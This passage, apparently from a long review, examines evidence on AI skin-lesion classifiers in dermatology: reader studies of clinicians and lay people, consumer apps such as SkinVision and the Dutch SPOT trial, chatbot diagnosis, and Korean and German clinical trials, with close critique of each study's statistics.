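These findings conflict less than they appear to. Way and colleagues grouped patients by self-reported race or ethnicity, which is a rough guide to skin colour. Their clinicians had clinical information as well as photographs, and a history can help when a rash is hard to interpret. The AI also did well for Black patients, who might have been at a disadvantage. It matched the panel in 67% of cases for both Black and White patients, and in 59% to 62% for the other groups. Groh and colleagues tested the effect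 of skin tone more directly, since they balanced their images for it, but Way and colleagues' study is closer to how a practice would use such a tool.

For skin cancer, almost nothing comparable exists. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) covered 37 systematic reviews, which mentioned 35 public image collections. Only three of those collections recorded skin tone. One of the reviews examined 114 studies, only one of which reported accuracy for every skin type. These counts concern algorithms working alone, but Groh and colleagues found that the gap widened when algorithms were used to give advice.

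### PanDerm on 128 conditions

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* also reports a test of PanDerm, the large model that helped clinicians with dermoscopic images, on ordinary photographs of 128 skin conditions. The test had 37 readers from five countries: 20 dermatologists and dermatology trainees, and 17 generalists. Only eight of the generalists were general practitioners. Seven were junior doctors who had not begun specialist training, one was a nurse and one was a clinical trial assistant. Each reader gave three diagnoses for each of up to 50 cases, first without the model's help and then with it.

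The share of cases with the right diagnosis among the three rose by 16.5 points for generalists and 10.3 points for the dermatology group. The published gain for all readers together is only 9.4 points, although an average over both groups should lie between their separate gains. The researchers seem to have averaged the overall result over readers but the group results over the 128 conditions, which gives a condition that appeared once as much weight as a common one. Generalists probably did gain more than the dermatology group, but 16.5 points is not what a typical generalist gained on a typical case.

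Generalists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses after seeing PanDerm's, compared with 12.9% in the dermatology group. They switched about 2.2 times as often and improved about 1.6 times as much, so their greater willingness to switch could explain all of their extra improvement.

On a four-point scale for the leading diagnosis, the model alone scored 3.6, compared with 2.83 for unaided readers and 3.08 for aided ones. Aid closed about a third of the gap between unaided readers and the model, compared with about two thirds for the physicians in the Google experiment. The comparison is loose because the rating scales and cases differ, but in both experiments generalists' reluctance to follow good advice limited the benefit.

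In Lee and colleagues' experiment on moles and melanomas of the palms and soles, a third of the 60 physicians worked in primary care, and the rest were dermatologists and dermatology residents. The AI chose only between nevus and melanoma, a much narrower choice than PanDerm's, and was trained on only 872 images from a single hospital in Seoul. The test images came from the same source, so the eight-point gain after the AI's advice is weak evidence of how primary care physicians elsewhere would perform with it.

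### Do the least skilled gain most?

Part of the claim follows from arithmetic, because weaker readers make more errors that the AI can correct, even if they trust it no more than stronger readers do. With the formula and switching rates from the earlier example of gains and losses, an AI that is right on 80% of images would add 32 percentage points for a reader who starts at 30% accuracy and fewer than six for one who starts at 80%.

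A strong specialist may also gain little from AI advice. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study in which a modern model was more accurate than readers with less than three years' experience, as accurate as those with three to ten years, and less accurate than those with more than ten.

But clinicians with more room to improve did not always gain more. The primary care physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment started with 13% of their leading diagnoses right and gained 9 percentage points from the weaker aid. Those in Xu and colleagues' experiment started at 11.5% and gained 25.8 points from a diagnosis with a confidence level. Since the two groups started at almost the same accuracy, the difference must come from the cases, the advice or how the physicians could use it. Groh and colleagues' primary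 care physicians also improved their leading diagnosis no more than the dermatologists did, although they made many more mistakes and changed their lists more often. Among the Vienna dermoscopy readers, too, experience explained only a small part of who gained.

When AI advice is wrong, the least skilled clinicians seem to give up a larger share of their correct answers than specialists do. But they have fewer correct answers to lose, so in open-ended diagnosis of rashes, where they are seldom right, their total loss can be as small as a specialist's. Bad advice is more dangerous in tasks they already do well. For example, primary care physicians working without AI recognize most harmless lesions as not being melanoma, and an AI that raises too many false alarms can lead them to mistake more of these lesions for melanoma.

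In pooled results reported by Sollis and colleagues, generalists' sensitivity rose by 27.9 percentage points with AI and their specificity fell by 6.3, while experts' sensitivity rose by only 2.1. Specificity does not always fall. Krakowski and colleagues pooled a different set of studies and found that non-dermatologists improved on both measures. When specificity does fall, false alarms can far outnumber the additional cancers found if cancer is rare. Among 1,000 lesions of which ten are cancers, Sollis and colleagues' figures would mean about three more cancers found and 62 more false alarms, or about 22 extra needless referrals for each additional cancer. That might be acceptable where dermatologists have time to see these patients, but generalists have the most to gain from AI where dermatologists are scarce.

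### From reader study to consulting room

Very little of this evidence comes from ordinary primary care. One of the reviews that Sollis and colleagues summarize covered 272 studies, only two of which reflected settings where skin cancer is as rare as in general practice. Another screened 473 records and found three studies that met basic criteria for primary care.

*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that Swedish primary care physicians using a phone app reached 100% sensitivity for invasive melanoma. Judging whether the app is useful also requires the number of melanomas and the specificity.

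*Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis* reports on a study of an AI tool in six primary care centres in rural and semi-rural Catalonia. Eleven general practitioners each wrote down three possible diagnoses, photographed the skin and then saw the AI's top five. They also said whether the result had helped them. The study excluded poor-quality images, which may make up a large share of those taken in a busy practice. Doctors' opinions of whether a tool helped are useful but limited, because doctors often don't learn whether a patient they didn't refer should have seen a specialist.

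Regulatory approval is a separate requirement. Krakowski and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any image-based dermatology AI. Sollis and colleagues report that in Europe, some phone apps detected melanoma poorly even though they had the CE certificate that medical devices need for sale there. Of the 37 reviews they gathered, 28 did not mention regulatory status, which makes it hard for a practice to learn from the research literature which tools it may use.

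A trial registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes an investigational phone app that shows primary care clinicians reference images and leaves the diagnosis to them. Its sponsor plans to compare the clinicians' answers with those of a dermatologist panel. This design removes the temptation to copy a label, but generalists have to match the images by eye, and similar images did not improve the diagnoses of the Vienna readers, most of whom were dermatologists.

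## Patients and other lay users of skin classifiers

Unlike participants in a reader study, people checking their own skin with an app have to choose which spot to examine, take a usable photograph and decide from the result whether to see a doctor. A dermatologist may notice irregular vessels and disregard a wrong "low risk" result, but most lay users can't check the result this way.

### Lay people and clinicians judging the same photographs

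Han, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Intelligence Dermatology*, tested only the last part of this task, judging a lesion with the classifier's help. They trained networks on 220,680 images of 174 skin disorders. 21 dermatologists, 26 dermatology residents and 23 people without medical training classified 240 photographs as benign or malignant, with no information about the patients. Each participant answered once unaided and again after seeing the AI's output, which included its three most likely diagnoses and a prediction of malignancy.

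With AI advice, the lay participants' sensitivity rose from 47.6% to 87.5% with no loss of specificity. The dermatologists and residents improved too, according to an interview about the study, *AI Improved Diagnosis of Skin Disorders, especially Distinguishing Benign from Malignant Tumors*. Krakowski and colleagues pooled five studies in which clinicians made the same kind of benign-or-malignant judgment, and found that sensitivity rose from 73.0% to 84.2% with AI and specificity from 78.4% to 79.6%. Lay people with advice detected about as large a share of cancers as clinicians with advice, though the image sets differed and may not have been equally difficult.

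The 40-point gain probably came from following a good classifier, since people who don't know what to look for are unlikely to improve that much by looking at the photographs again. They would therefore do worse with a weaker classifier, as the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment did when the AI was wrong. Classifiers are also likely to make more mistakes on pictures that people take themselves. Han's team planned to use data from a website running their AI to look for problems that might arise in telemedicine, according to Medical Xpress' *New artificial intelligence system can empower medical professionals in diagnosing skin disease* (2020).

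### Photographs that patients took themselves

The triage test by Tschandl and colleagues used 1,521 dermoscopic photographs of 596 lesions. Ninety-three participants in a randomized trial of skin self-examination took the photographs. Each had at least two risk factors, such as skin that burns easily or a family history of melanoma. An ordinary phone needs an extra lens to take dermoscopic images.

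The network named the exact disease correctly in 53.9% of these images, compared with 76.2% of the professionally collected ones. It nevertheless flagged nearly every patient with skin cancer:

| Unit of analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 58.7% | 93.3% |
| Lesion | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Patient | 95.2% | 59.2% |

One image above the cutoff was enough to flag a patient, so each additional photograph gave the network another chance to detect a cancer. If it detects a cancer in 58.7% of images and its errors on different images are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.413², or 83%, with two images and 93% with three. Participants took about 2.6 images per lesion, so the observed 81.1% is slightly lower than independent errors would give. The network probably tended to miss the same lesions in different images.

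Each additional photograph of a harmless lesion was also another chance for a false alarm, so specificity fell to 59.2% per patient. These false alarms may have raised the sensitivity per patient, because a patient with cancer counts as correctly flagged even if the network missed the cancer and flagged a harmless lesion instead. Participants photographed about six lesions each. If one was cancer and five were harmless, the network would wrongly flag at least one of the five about 46% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Such a false alarm helps if a dermatologist then examines all of the patient's skin, but may not if the doctor looks only at the flagged spot.

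The percentages imply that the network flagged 20 of 21 patients with skin cancer, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 76%. Of the 37 malignant lesions, 29 were actinic keratoses or intraepithelial carcinomas and none were melanomas, so the test provides no evidence of how many melanomas such a system would miss. For lesions that were not removed, the reference standard was one dermatologist's examination.

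Tschandl and colleagues also gave some of the photographs to the 155 readers in their wrong-advice experiment, after removing poor-quality images and lesions without pigment. When shown the network's real percentages, the least experienced readers reached about the experts' level. Patients could therefore also benefit from sending their photographs to a clinician who uses AI, and would not have to judge the advice themselves.

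### How accurate are consumer apps?

Early studies of skin cancer apps provided little evidence about ordinary users. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman et al., 2020) reviewed nine studies of six apps. Clinicians, not app users, had chosen the lesions and taken the pictures. The studies were small, and the apps could not evaluate many of the images.

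SkinVision, a Dutch app, has since become one of the most studied. Its network rates a photograph as low or high risk. In the version that a Dutch insurer offered in 2019, teledermatologists reviewed every photograph and could correct the rating within 48 hours.

Mednet's slide set *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 70.4% from a multicentre validation study. SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals* gives the same sensitivity but a specificity of 80.1%. The slides list 80.1% separately from the overall result, next to another specificity of 32.9%, so SkinVision's figure appears to cover only some of the lesions. For users, a specificity of 70.4% means about 30 false alarms per 100 harmless lesions, while 80.1% would mean about 20.

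A study found that SkinVision's app had a sensitivity of 83% in a high-risk population. The company pointed out that the data came from 2021 to 2023 and said that updated versions reach about 90%. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that apps in some studies rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk, and concludes that the evidence does not support using apps as standalone diagnostic tools.

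### A Dutch insurer offers the app to 2.2 million adults

In 2019, a Dutch health insurer offered the SkinVision app free to 2.2 million adults. About 2% installed it, and about 1% completed at least one assessment. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared a year of insurance claims from 18,960 users with those from 56,880 non-users matched on age, sex, socioeconomic status, area, other illnesses and history of skin cancer.

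| Per 1,000 people in one year | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People with a skin cancer claim | 41 | 31 |
| People with a precancer claim | 21 | 16 |
| People with a claim for moles | 45 | 12 |
| People with a claim for other benign skin tumours | 14 | 5 |
| Biopsies and excisions by general practitioners | 75 | 34 |

With the categories combined, 6.0% of users and 4.6% of non-users had a claim for cancer or precancer, while 5.9% of users and 1.7% of non-users had one for a benign lesion. Compared with non-users, about three additional users had a claim for a benign lesion for each additional user with a claim for cancer or precancer. The real number of extra consultations was probably higher, because the data did not include ordinary visits to general practitioners.

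The additional care cost €2,567 for each extra person found to have cancer or precancer. Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimated that this would fall to €1,119 if the app made no mistakes, so false alarms and missed cancers would account for more than half of the €2,567.

People who worry about their skin are more likely both to use an app and to see a doctor, so part of the difference might not be caused by the app. The results for users who received only low-risk ratings suggest this. They were about twice as likely as their matched non-users to have a claim for a benign lesion (3.5% against 1.7%), but hardly more likely to have one for cancer (2.8% against 2.6%). Some may have been worried from the start, and the rating may not have reassured them.

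Teledermatologists also downgraded 33.8% of the network's high-risk ratings and upgraded 2.8% of its low-risk ones. Without this review, the app would presumably have sent more people with harmless lesions to a doctor.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues suggest targeting people at high risk, since more of the app's alarms would be correct in that group. But among people who had already had skin cancer or precancer, app users had fewer cancer claims than matched non-users (odds ratio 0.83) and a similar number of claims for benign lesions. They also had fewer claims for unrelated skin conditions, so they may have sought less care than the non-users. The result neither supports nor rules out a benefit from targeting.

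### Randomizing access to the app

The SPOT trial assigned access to SkinVision at random, so worried people were no more likely than others to be offered it. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* reports the first-year results for 19,009 customers of another Dutch insurer. About three fifths were offered the app for free, and the rest had usual care. The researchers compared everyone offered the app, whether or not they used it, with everyone in the control group.

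Skin cancer was diagnosed in 2.7% of the app group and 2.3% of the control group. The difference of 0.4 percentage points was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.85) ranges from no benefit to about eight more people diagnosed per 1,000. The difference in claims for benign lesions was clearer, with 3.9% in the app group and 2.6% in the control group. Average costs were €63 per person with the app and €47 without it.

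Melanoma was slightly less common in the app group, at 0.26% compared with 0.31%, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. At these rates, only about 50 people in the trial had melanoma, far too few to show whether the app led to earlier diagnosis. Neither this result nor the insurance claims show whether doctors found the extra cancers at an earlier stage. Some may have been slow-growing lesions that would never have caused harm.

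Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suggested that joining it had prompted people in the control group to have suspicious spots checked. The researchers had told them to see their general practitioner if a lesion worried them. Among trial participants, 6.7% had a diagnosis of cancer or precancer, compared with 2.4% of people who had not responded to the invitation. People who already had a suspicious spot may also have been more likely to join. In either case, the trial compared the app with usual care among people who were unusually attentive to their skin. The app might add more for people who would otherwise do nothing.

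The trial is continuing, but both groups received access to the app for the second year. Later results will therefore compare earlier with later access, and cannot show what happens to people who never get the app. SkinVision helped fund the trial, although the researchers initiated and designed it.

### Following the app's advice

An app can reduce needless visits only if people with harmless lesions accept a low-risk result. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues tested the app in three Dutch primary care practices (*Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, 2023). Of the patients who had a benign lesion and a low-risk rating, 54% said the result would reassure them enough to cancel their appointment, but they risked nothing by saying so because they were already seeing a doctor.

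Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine checking a mole with an app. Each person saw a high-risk and a low-risk result from AI alone, and the same two results from AI with a teledermatologist. These shares combine the published groups:

| Intended response | AI alone | AI and teledermatologist |
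|---|---|---|
| Low risk: no appointment unless the mole changes | 45% | 57% |
| Low risk: appointment within a week | 34% | 28% |
| High risk: no prompt appointment | 10% | 6% |

The teledermatologist also raised average trust from 66 to 77 on a 100-point scale. But adding a dermatologist to every assessment would use the time that apps are meant to save. Swain and colleagues suggest limiting the review to high-risk results, or offering it to worried users with low-risk ones. People also seem willing to pay for human involvement. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* reports that 1,953 people surveyed within a Dutch randomized trial placed a higher value on advice that involved a dermatologist.

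People's reasons for using the app also affected their plans. When AI alone gave a high-risk result, 12% of people asked to imagine using the app out of curiosity did not plan a prompt appointment, compared with 7% of those asked to imagine being worried. An app promoted to the general public will attract some curious users, who may ignore high-risk results.

These are intentions about an imaginary mole, from members of a hospital's patient panel with an average age of 62. People might react differently to a real spot on their own skin. In the insurance study, users with only low-risk results still had twice the usual rate of claims for benign lesions.

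### Chatbots

General-purpose chatbots can also assess photographs of skin, but the studies covered here measured only the chatbot's diagnosis. Sattler, Chetla and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo*, concluded that neither model could diagnose melanoma reliably. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* imitated an untrained user by sending three chatbots images of basal cell carcinomas and similar-looking lesions and asking for the most likely diagnosis in the same words each time. A real user might send a blurred picture, mention that the spot bleeds or keep asking until the answer is reassuring. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so any accuracy figures may be out of date.

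Xu and colleagues' experiment is more informative about how people respond to a language model's text. The model's written explanations made lay participants follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, but had no clear benefit or harm for primary care physicians. A chatbot that explains itself fluently may therefore be riskier for patients than for doctors, although the two groups had different tasks.

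### Needless visits or delayed diagnoses

Whether an app mainly adds visits or delays diagnoses depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose people photograph 1,000 lesions, 20 of them cancers. At 86.9% sensitivity and 70.4% specificity, the app flags about 17 cancers and 290 harmless lesions as high risk, and rates about 3 cancers and 690 harmless lesions as low risk. Suppose also that everyone with a high-risk result sees a doctor, and that half of the people who had planned a visit cancel it after a low-risk result.

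| | If all users had planned to see a doctor | If no users had planned to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | About 1 diagnosis delayed | About 17 examined sooner |
| Harmless lesions | About 345 visits avoided | About 290 visits added |

The number of cancers and the share of people who cancel are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. The Dutch results look more like the right-hand column, because access to the app increased care for harmless lesions.

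*Cost-Effectiveness of an AI-Based Smartphone App* (2025), a cost model, illustrates the opposite risk. For squamous cell carcinoma, it estimated a cost of €228 per person and a detection rate of 70.6% with the app, compared with €233 and 92.2% without it. Saving €5 per person is a poor return for missing that many more cancers. Even the saving was uncertain, since using the app detected fewer cancers in all of the model's simulations and cost more in 44.1% of them.

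Wakkee's team plans to study the app as a triage tool to help people who are already worried about a spot decide whether they need to see a doctor. This use would be closer to the left-hand column, where the app could save many visits but each missed cancer is more likely to delay treatment. In a pilot study of 50 patients who wanted to see their general practitioner about a lesion, half said they would stay at home after a low-risk result. The team is now studying what people actually do after getting their result.

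## Trials with patients in the clinic

Doctors who see a patient in person can ask whether a lesion bleeds, feel how firm it is and compare it with the patient's other moles. A mole that looks different from the others is more suspicious. A classifier usually receives only photographs, sometimes with the patient's age and sex. In an earlier study, Han and colleagues found that their algorithm was nearly as accurate as a dermatologist who saw only photographs, but less accurate than an actual medical examination.

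Some patients also have diseases that are not among the classifier's categories. Kim's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, cites a study of 340 teledermatology cases in which an algorithm's first diagnosis was right 41.2% of the time and general practitioners' 49.3%. Kim attributes the algorithm's lower score to the roughly 10% of cases with diseases outside its categories. But if it got all of those wrong, it was right on about 46% of the others, so the missing categories probably explain only part of the gap.

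Cancers made up about 14% and 18% of the lesions in the two Korean studies below, and melanomas made up 17% of the lesions in a German study. These shares are lower than in most reader studies but far higher than in ordinary practice.

A wrong decision in the clinic can also harm a patient, so doctors may be more cautious there than when judging images on a screen. The Korean trainees had less reason to be cautious, because an attending dermatologist also examined every patient.

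### A randomized trial with eight trainees

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Korean trial that reviews cite as Han and colleagues. The trial included 576 patients at a large hospital in Seoul who had a lesion that they or a physician suspected was cancer. Four first-year dermatology residents and four interns who had just qualified as doctors examined the patients. Random assignment determined whether the trainee had AI advice for each patient.

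According to Kim, who worked on the trial, the trainee took a history, examined and photographed the lesion, and gave up to three diagnoses. In the AI group, the trainee then uploaded one to three photographs with the patient's age and sex, saw five suggested diagnoses and a malignancy score, and could revise the diagnoses given earlier. The trainees used good cameras in a studio with controlled lighting and uploaded only pictures they considered adequate, so the trial provides little evidence about hurried or blurred photographs.

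The first diagnosis was right for 53.9% of patients in the AI group and 43.8% in the unaided group (P = 0.019). The interns accounted for the gain, with 54.7% of their first diagnoses right in the AI group and 30.7% in the unaided group. Kim's thesis also reports the AI group's accuracy before the doctors saw the AI's advice. The thesis's figures are about one percentage point lower than the published ones, probably because they come from an earlier version of the analysis.

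| | Unaided group | AI group before advice | AI group after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 29.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Residents | 56.6% | 50.3% | 51.7% |
| All trainees | 43.4% | 40.0% | 52.5% |

Residents were about five points less accurate in the AI group than in the unaided group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's advice does not explain the gap, because residents in the AI group were already six points behind before they saw it, and it then raised their accuracy slightly. They had probably received harder cases by chance.

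Although the trial included 576 patients, only eight trainees made all the diagnoses, which limits what it shows about trainees in general. The statistical test for the main result treated each patient as a separate observation. After seeing the advice, one trainee became 5.3 points less accurate and another 41.4 points more accurate. The average gain across trainees was 12.4 points (P = 0.059). A trial with 40 trainees and the same number of patients would have shown more reliably whether other beginners would benefit.

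The researchers barred all the trainees from using dermoscopy. This kept the comparison simple, because the algorithm worked from ordinary photographs, but it removed a tool that dermatologists routinely use. The trial therefore shows that AI helps interns who examine a lesion with the naked eye, but not whether it would help a resident with a dermatoscope, or whether teaching the interns dermoscopy would have helped them more.

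The patients had 83 different conditions, 30 of which were not among the algorithm's 178 categories. According to the thesis, the algorithm's top three suggestions were all wrong in about 27% of cases. In those cases, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2%. If the drop is in percentage points, wrong suggestions lowered overall accuracy by about 3 points, much less than the advice raised it in the other cases. An algorithm that could indicate when a lesion fits none of its categories might avoid some of this loss.

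The trial mainly measured whether trainees named the disease correctly, so it provides less evidence about finding cancer. Kim counted a lesion as suspected cancer if any of the trainee's diagnoses was malignant. Sensitivity was 84.2% with AI and 75.6% without it, and specificity was 69.3% with AI and 63.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages imply only 38 cancers in the AI group and 45 in the unaided group, too few to detect a moderate improvement.

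Trainees also seem to have needed practice with the tool. The advice did not improve the accuracy of their first diagnosis in their first ten cases, but it added up to 22 points in later cases. These figures come from small samples, but a brief reader study could miss a benefit that appears only after people learn to use the advice.

### A second Korean study and the count of randomized trials

Before the randomized trial, some of the same researchers tested an earlier version of the algorithm on 285 patients at two Korean hospitals. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) split the patients into an AI group and a control group by whether their hospital numbers were odd or even. Eleven dermatology trainees and seven interns diagnosed the patients. For patients in the AI group, the doctors then saw the algorithm's three suggestions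 and a malignancy score. For those in the control group, they looked at the photographs again without AI.

| | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI group, 144 patients | 46.5% | 58.3% |
| Control group, 141 patients | 46.1% | 51.8% |

Most experiments with AI advice lack a control group that takes a second look without AI. In this trial, accuracy rose by 11.8 points in the AI group and by 5.7 points in the control group. If a second look helped both groups equally, it accounts for nearly half of the AI group's improvement. However, the control group's rise could be due to chance, and so could the final difference between the groups (P = 0.27).

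The trainees changed their first diagnosis for 41 of the 144 patients in the AI group, and 29 of the new diagnoses were right. Since the number of right diagnoses rose by 17, the other 12 changes must all have replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. The trainees corrected 29 of their 77 mistakes and gave up 12 of their 67 right diagnoses, or 18%. That is a better ratio than Maron's dermatologists achieved with images of melanomas and nevi, but wrong advice still did harm.

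The improvement did not extend to finding cancer. In their first diagnoses, trainees recognized 18 of 23 cancers before the advice and 17 after it, while the number of benign lesions they called benign rose from 107 to 114 of 121. The algorithm's first diagnosis was malignant for only 12 of the 23 cancers. Kim and colleagues suspect that the many benign images in its training made it favour benign diagnoses. Its malignancy score rated 19 of the 23 cancers as high risk, but also 36 of the 121 benign lesions. A trainee could therefore see a benign diagnosis at the top of the list next to a high-risk warning, and the diagnosis seems to have had more influence.

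In both Korean studies, trainees with AI were slightly more accurate than the algorithm alone (58.3% vs. 53.5% in this study and 52.5% vs. 49.2% in the randomized trial). Readers of stored images often did no better than the network. The trainees had examined the patient, so they had information the algorithm lacked, which may have helped them reject some of its mistakes. But the differences amount to 7 and 10 patients, too few to rule out chance.

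Reviews differ on how many randomized trials there are. Krakowski and colleagues describe the patients in both Korean studies as randomized. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found three randomized trials in the field, and only the one with 576 patients tested AI advice for non-expert doctors. Another concerned treatment recommendations for acne. The third concerned AI-assisted surveillance, which was about as accurate as the comparison but not cost-effective over two years.

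One randomized trial and one quasi-randomized study have compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI advice. The smaller, quasi-randomized study, by Kim and colleagues, assigned patients to groups by patient number. This method is predictable, so staff who knew which group came next could have influenced who joined it, even unintentionally. The AI group had 7 basal cell carcinomas and the control group had 18, and interns examined more of the patients in the AI group. Kim and colleagues state that the groups were not truly comparable. The Dutch trial of the SkinVision app was also randomized, but it tested the effect of giving patients access to an app, not the effect of AI on a doctor's judgment.

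### Melanomas and excisions in two German clinics

*Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler, Blum and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 22 dermatologists at Heidelberg's university hospital and a private practice. The dermatologists, who used dermoscopy, picked out 228 suspicious lesions that were either nevi or melanomas during full-body examinations of 188 patients. They rated each lesion's probability of malignancy from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a diagnosis of melanoma, and chose between no action, follow-up and excision. They then received a malignancy score from a commercially approved network and could revise both answers.

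| | Before the AI score | After the AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas rated malignant, of 38 | 32 | 38 |
| Nevi rated benign, of 190 | 137 | 159 |
| Correct ratings, of 228 | 169 (74.1%) | 197 (86.4%) |
| Nevi chosen for excision, of 190 | 104 | 84 |

With the network's help, dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma rose from 84.2% to 100%, and they chose to remove 19.2% fewer nevi. These benefits are larger than those in most reader studies, but the gain in sensitivity comes from only six melanomas. The dermatologists recognized all 38 melanomas, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 90.8% to 100%, so dermatologists using this network elsewhere might still miss up to about one melanoma in eleven.

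Even without AI, dermatologists might have removed some of the six melanomas. They first rated 53 nevi as malignant but wanted to remove 104, so they were willing to excise at least 51 nevi that they considered probably benign. They may well have also chosen to excise some of the melanomas they had rated below 0.5. Sensitivity based on these ratings therefore probably overstates how many cancers dermatologists would have missed without AI.

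After the advice, dermatologists rated 22 fewer nevi as malignant and wanted to remove 20 fewer. They still wanted to remove at least 53 nevi that they rated benign. The score apparently changed their opinion of particular lesions without making them less cautious about doubtful ones.

Avoiding an excision is a benefit only if the lesion left in place is harmless, but just 125 of the 228 lesions had a tissue diagnosis. If these included all 38 melanomas, pathologists examined at most 87 nevi, so at least 17 of the 104 nevi that dermatologists had first wanted to remove had no tissue diagnosis. For these, the reference standard was follow-up or expert consensus. A slow-growing melanoma among them could be counted as an unnecessary excision avoided until someone noticed its growth.

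The study had no control group that reconsidered its decisions without AI. In the smaller Korean study, a second look without AI was followed by a gain of 5.7 points, so a second look may also explain part of the 12.3-point gain in Germany. Dermatologists may also make their first decision less carefully when they know they'll soon see the AI's opinion.

According to HCPLive's *Dermatologists Working with Convolutional Neural Networks Showed Improvement in Melanoma Identification*, the team restricted the study to nevi and melanomas for statistical reasons. The study therefore didn't test the network on basal cell carcinomas or inflamed keratoses, which dermatologists see regularly. Dermatologists with at most five years' experience assessed about three quarters of the lesions, and those with less dermoscopy experience improved most, so the results apply mainly to less experienced specialists.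 This was the only study of dermatologists with AI that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues could include in their pooled estimates, so its results strongly influence the literature.

### A contest winner outside the archive

An algorithm that does well on stored images can do much worse on patients. Menzies and colleagues (2023) tested two algorithms, their own with the seven usual categories and the winner of the 2018 ISIC contest, on lesions that clinicians had already scheduled for biopsy or excision. Clinicians diagnosed the same lesions in person without seeing the algorithms' output, so the study compared clinicians with AI but did not test the effect of AI advice. This part of the study included 172 lesions from 124 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI accurate in diagnosing suspicious skin lesions* (2023). Matin and Dinnes (2023) report the results in *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented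 lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence*.

| | Correct diagnoses, of 172 |
|---|---|
| The team's own algorithm | 127 (74%) |
| Specialists | 125 (73%) |
| Winner of the 2018 contest | 105 (61%) |
| Novices | 90 (52%) |

The contest winner had been right on 85.1% of the contest images and had beaten expert readers in an earlier study, but it was clearly less accurate than specialists with real patients.

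Part of the fall comes from the mix of lesions. Nearly a third of the clinic's lesions were melanomas, which are hard to recognize, whereas the contest set consisted mostly of nevi. The team's own algorithm recognized 51% of melanomas and 88% of nevi. At these rates, its accuracy would be 84% on a set with nine nevi for every melanoma, but only 72% on the clinic's 73 nevi and 55 melanomas. The clinic's nevi were probably also harder to recognize, since someone had found each of them suspicious enough to remove, unlike many of those in the image archive.

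Both algorithms were tested on the same lesions, and the team's own diagnosed 22 more of them correctly. The difference must therefore come from the algorithms and how well they handled the images, which came from a mobile phone system. Most of the contest's test images came from institutions that had also supplied training images, so an algorithm could do well by learning the effects of those institutions' cameras and lighting. In Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking study, the network's balanced accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower on images from an unfamiliar clinic. A contest winner has usually also had some luck with the test set, which doesn't carry over to new patients. The published comparison can't separate these causes. That would require photographing the same lesions with both kinds of camera.

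The specialists and the team's own algorithm were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. Specialists recognized more of the 55 melanomas (34, compared with 28 for the algorithm), while the algorithm recognized more of the 73 nevi (64, compared with 54). Because all the lesions were already due for removal, the 21 melanomas that specialists misdiagnosed would still have reached a pathologist. If the algorithm had decided which lesions to remove, some of the 27 melanomas it misdiagnosed might have been left in place.

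The second part of the study tested such decisions on 5,696 lesions from 66 high-risk patients, or about 86 per person. The researchers used thresholds to convert the algorithms' percentages into a choice between dismissing, monitoring and taking a biopsy. Three of the five versions they tried produced worse decisions than both specialists and novices. Menzies and colleagues suggest that better thresholds might improve the results. That is possible, but a program that judges each lesion separately cannot take into account whether it stands out from the patient's other lesions, as a clinician can.

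Matin and Dinnes point out that the study excluded unpigmented lesions, lesions of 3 mm or less, and people with darker skin. They also question what an algorithm working alone could contribute once a clinician has decided to remove the lesion. They would rather see tests of clinicians working with AI, for example when novices assess everyone referred to a hospital.

### High-risk patients and biopsied lesions

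The trial by Jahn and colleagues was closer to an ordinary mole check. Seven Swiss dermatologists examined 114 patients at high risk of melanoma and used AI on every mole of at least 3 mm and any smaller one that looked suspicious, 1,204 lesions in all. According to Krakowski and colleagues, the dermatologists saw the results of two AI systems after making their own assessment and could then change it. The trial tested whether AI advice helps when nearly all lesions are harmless. However, when there was no tissue diagnosis, Jahn and colleagues counted agreement between the dermatologist and the AI as correct, so the trial can't show how often both were wrong.

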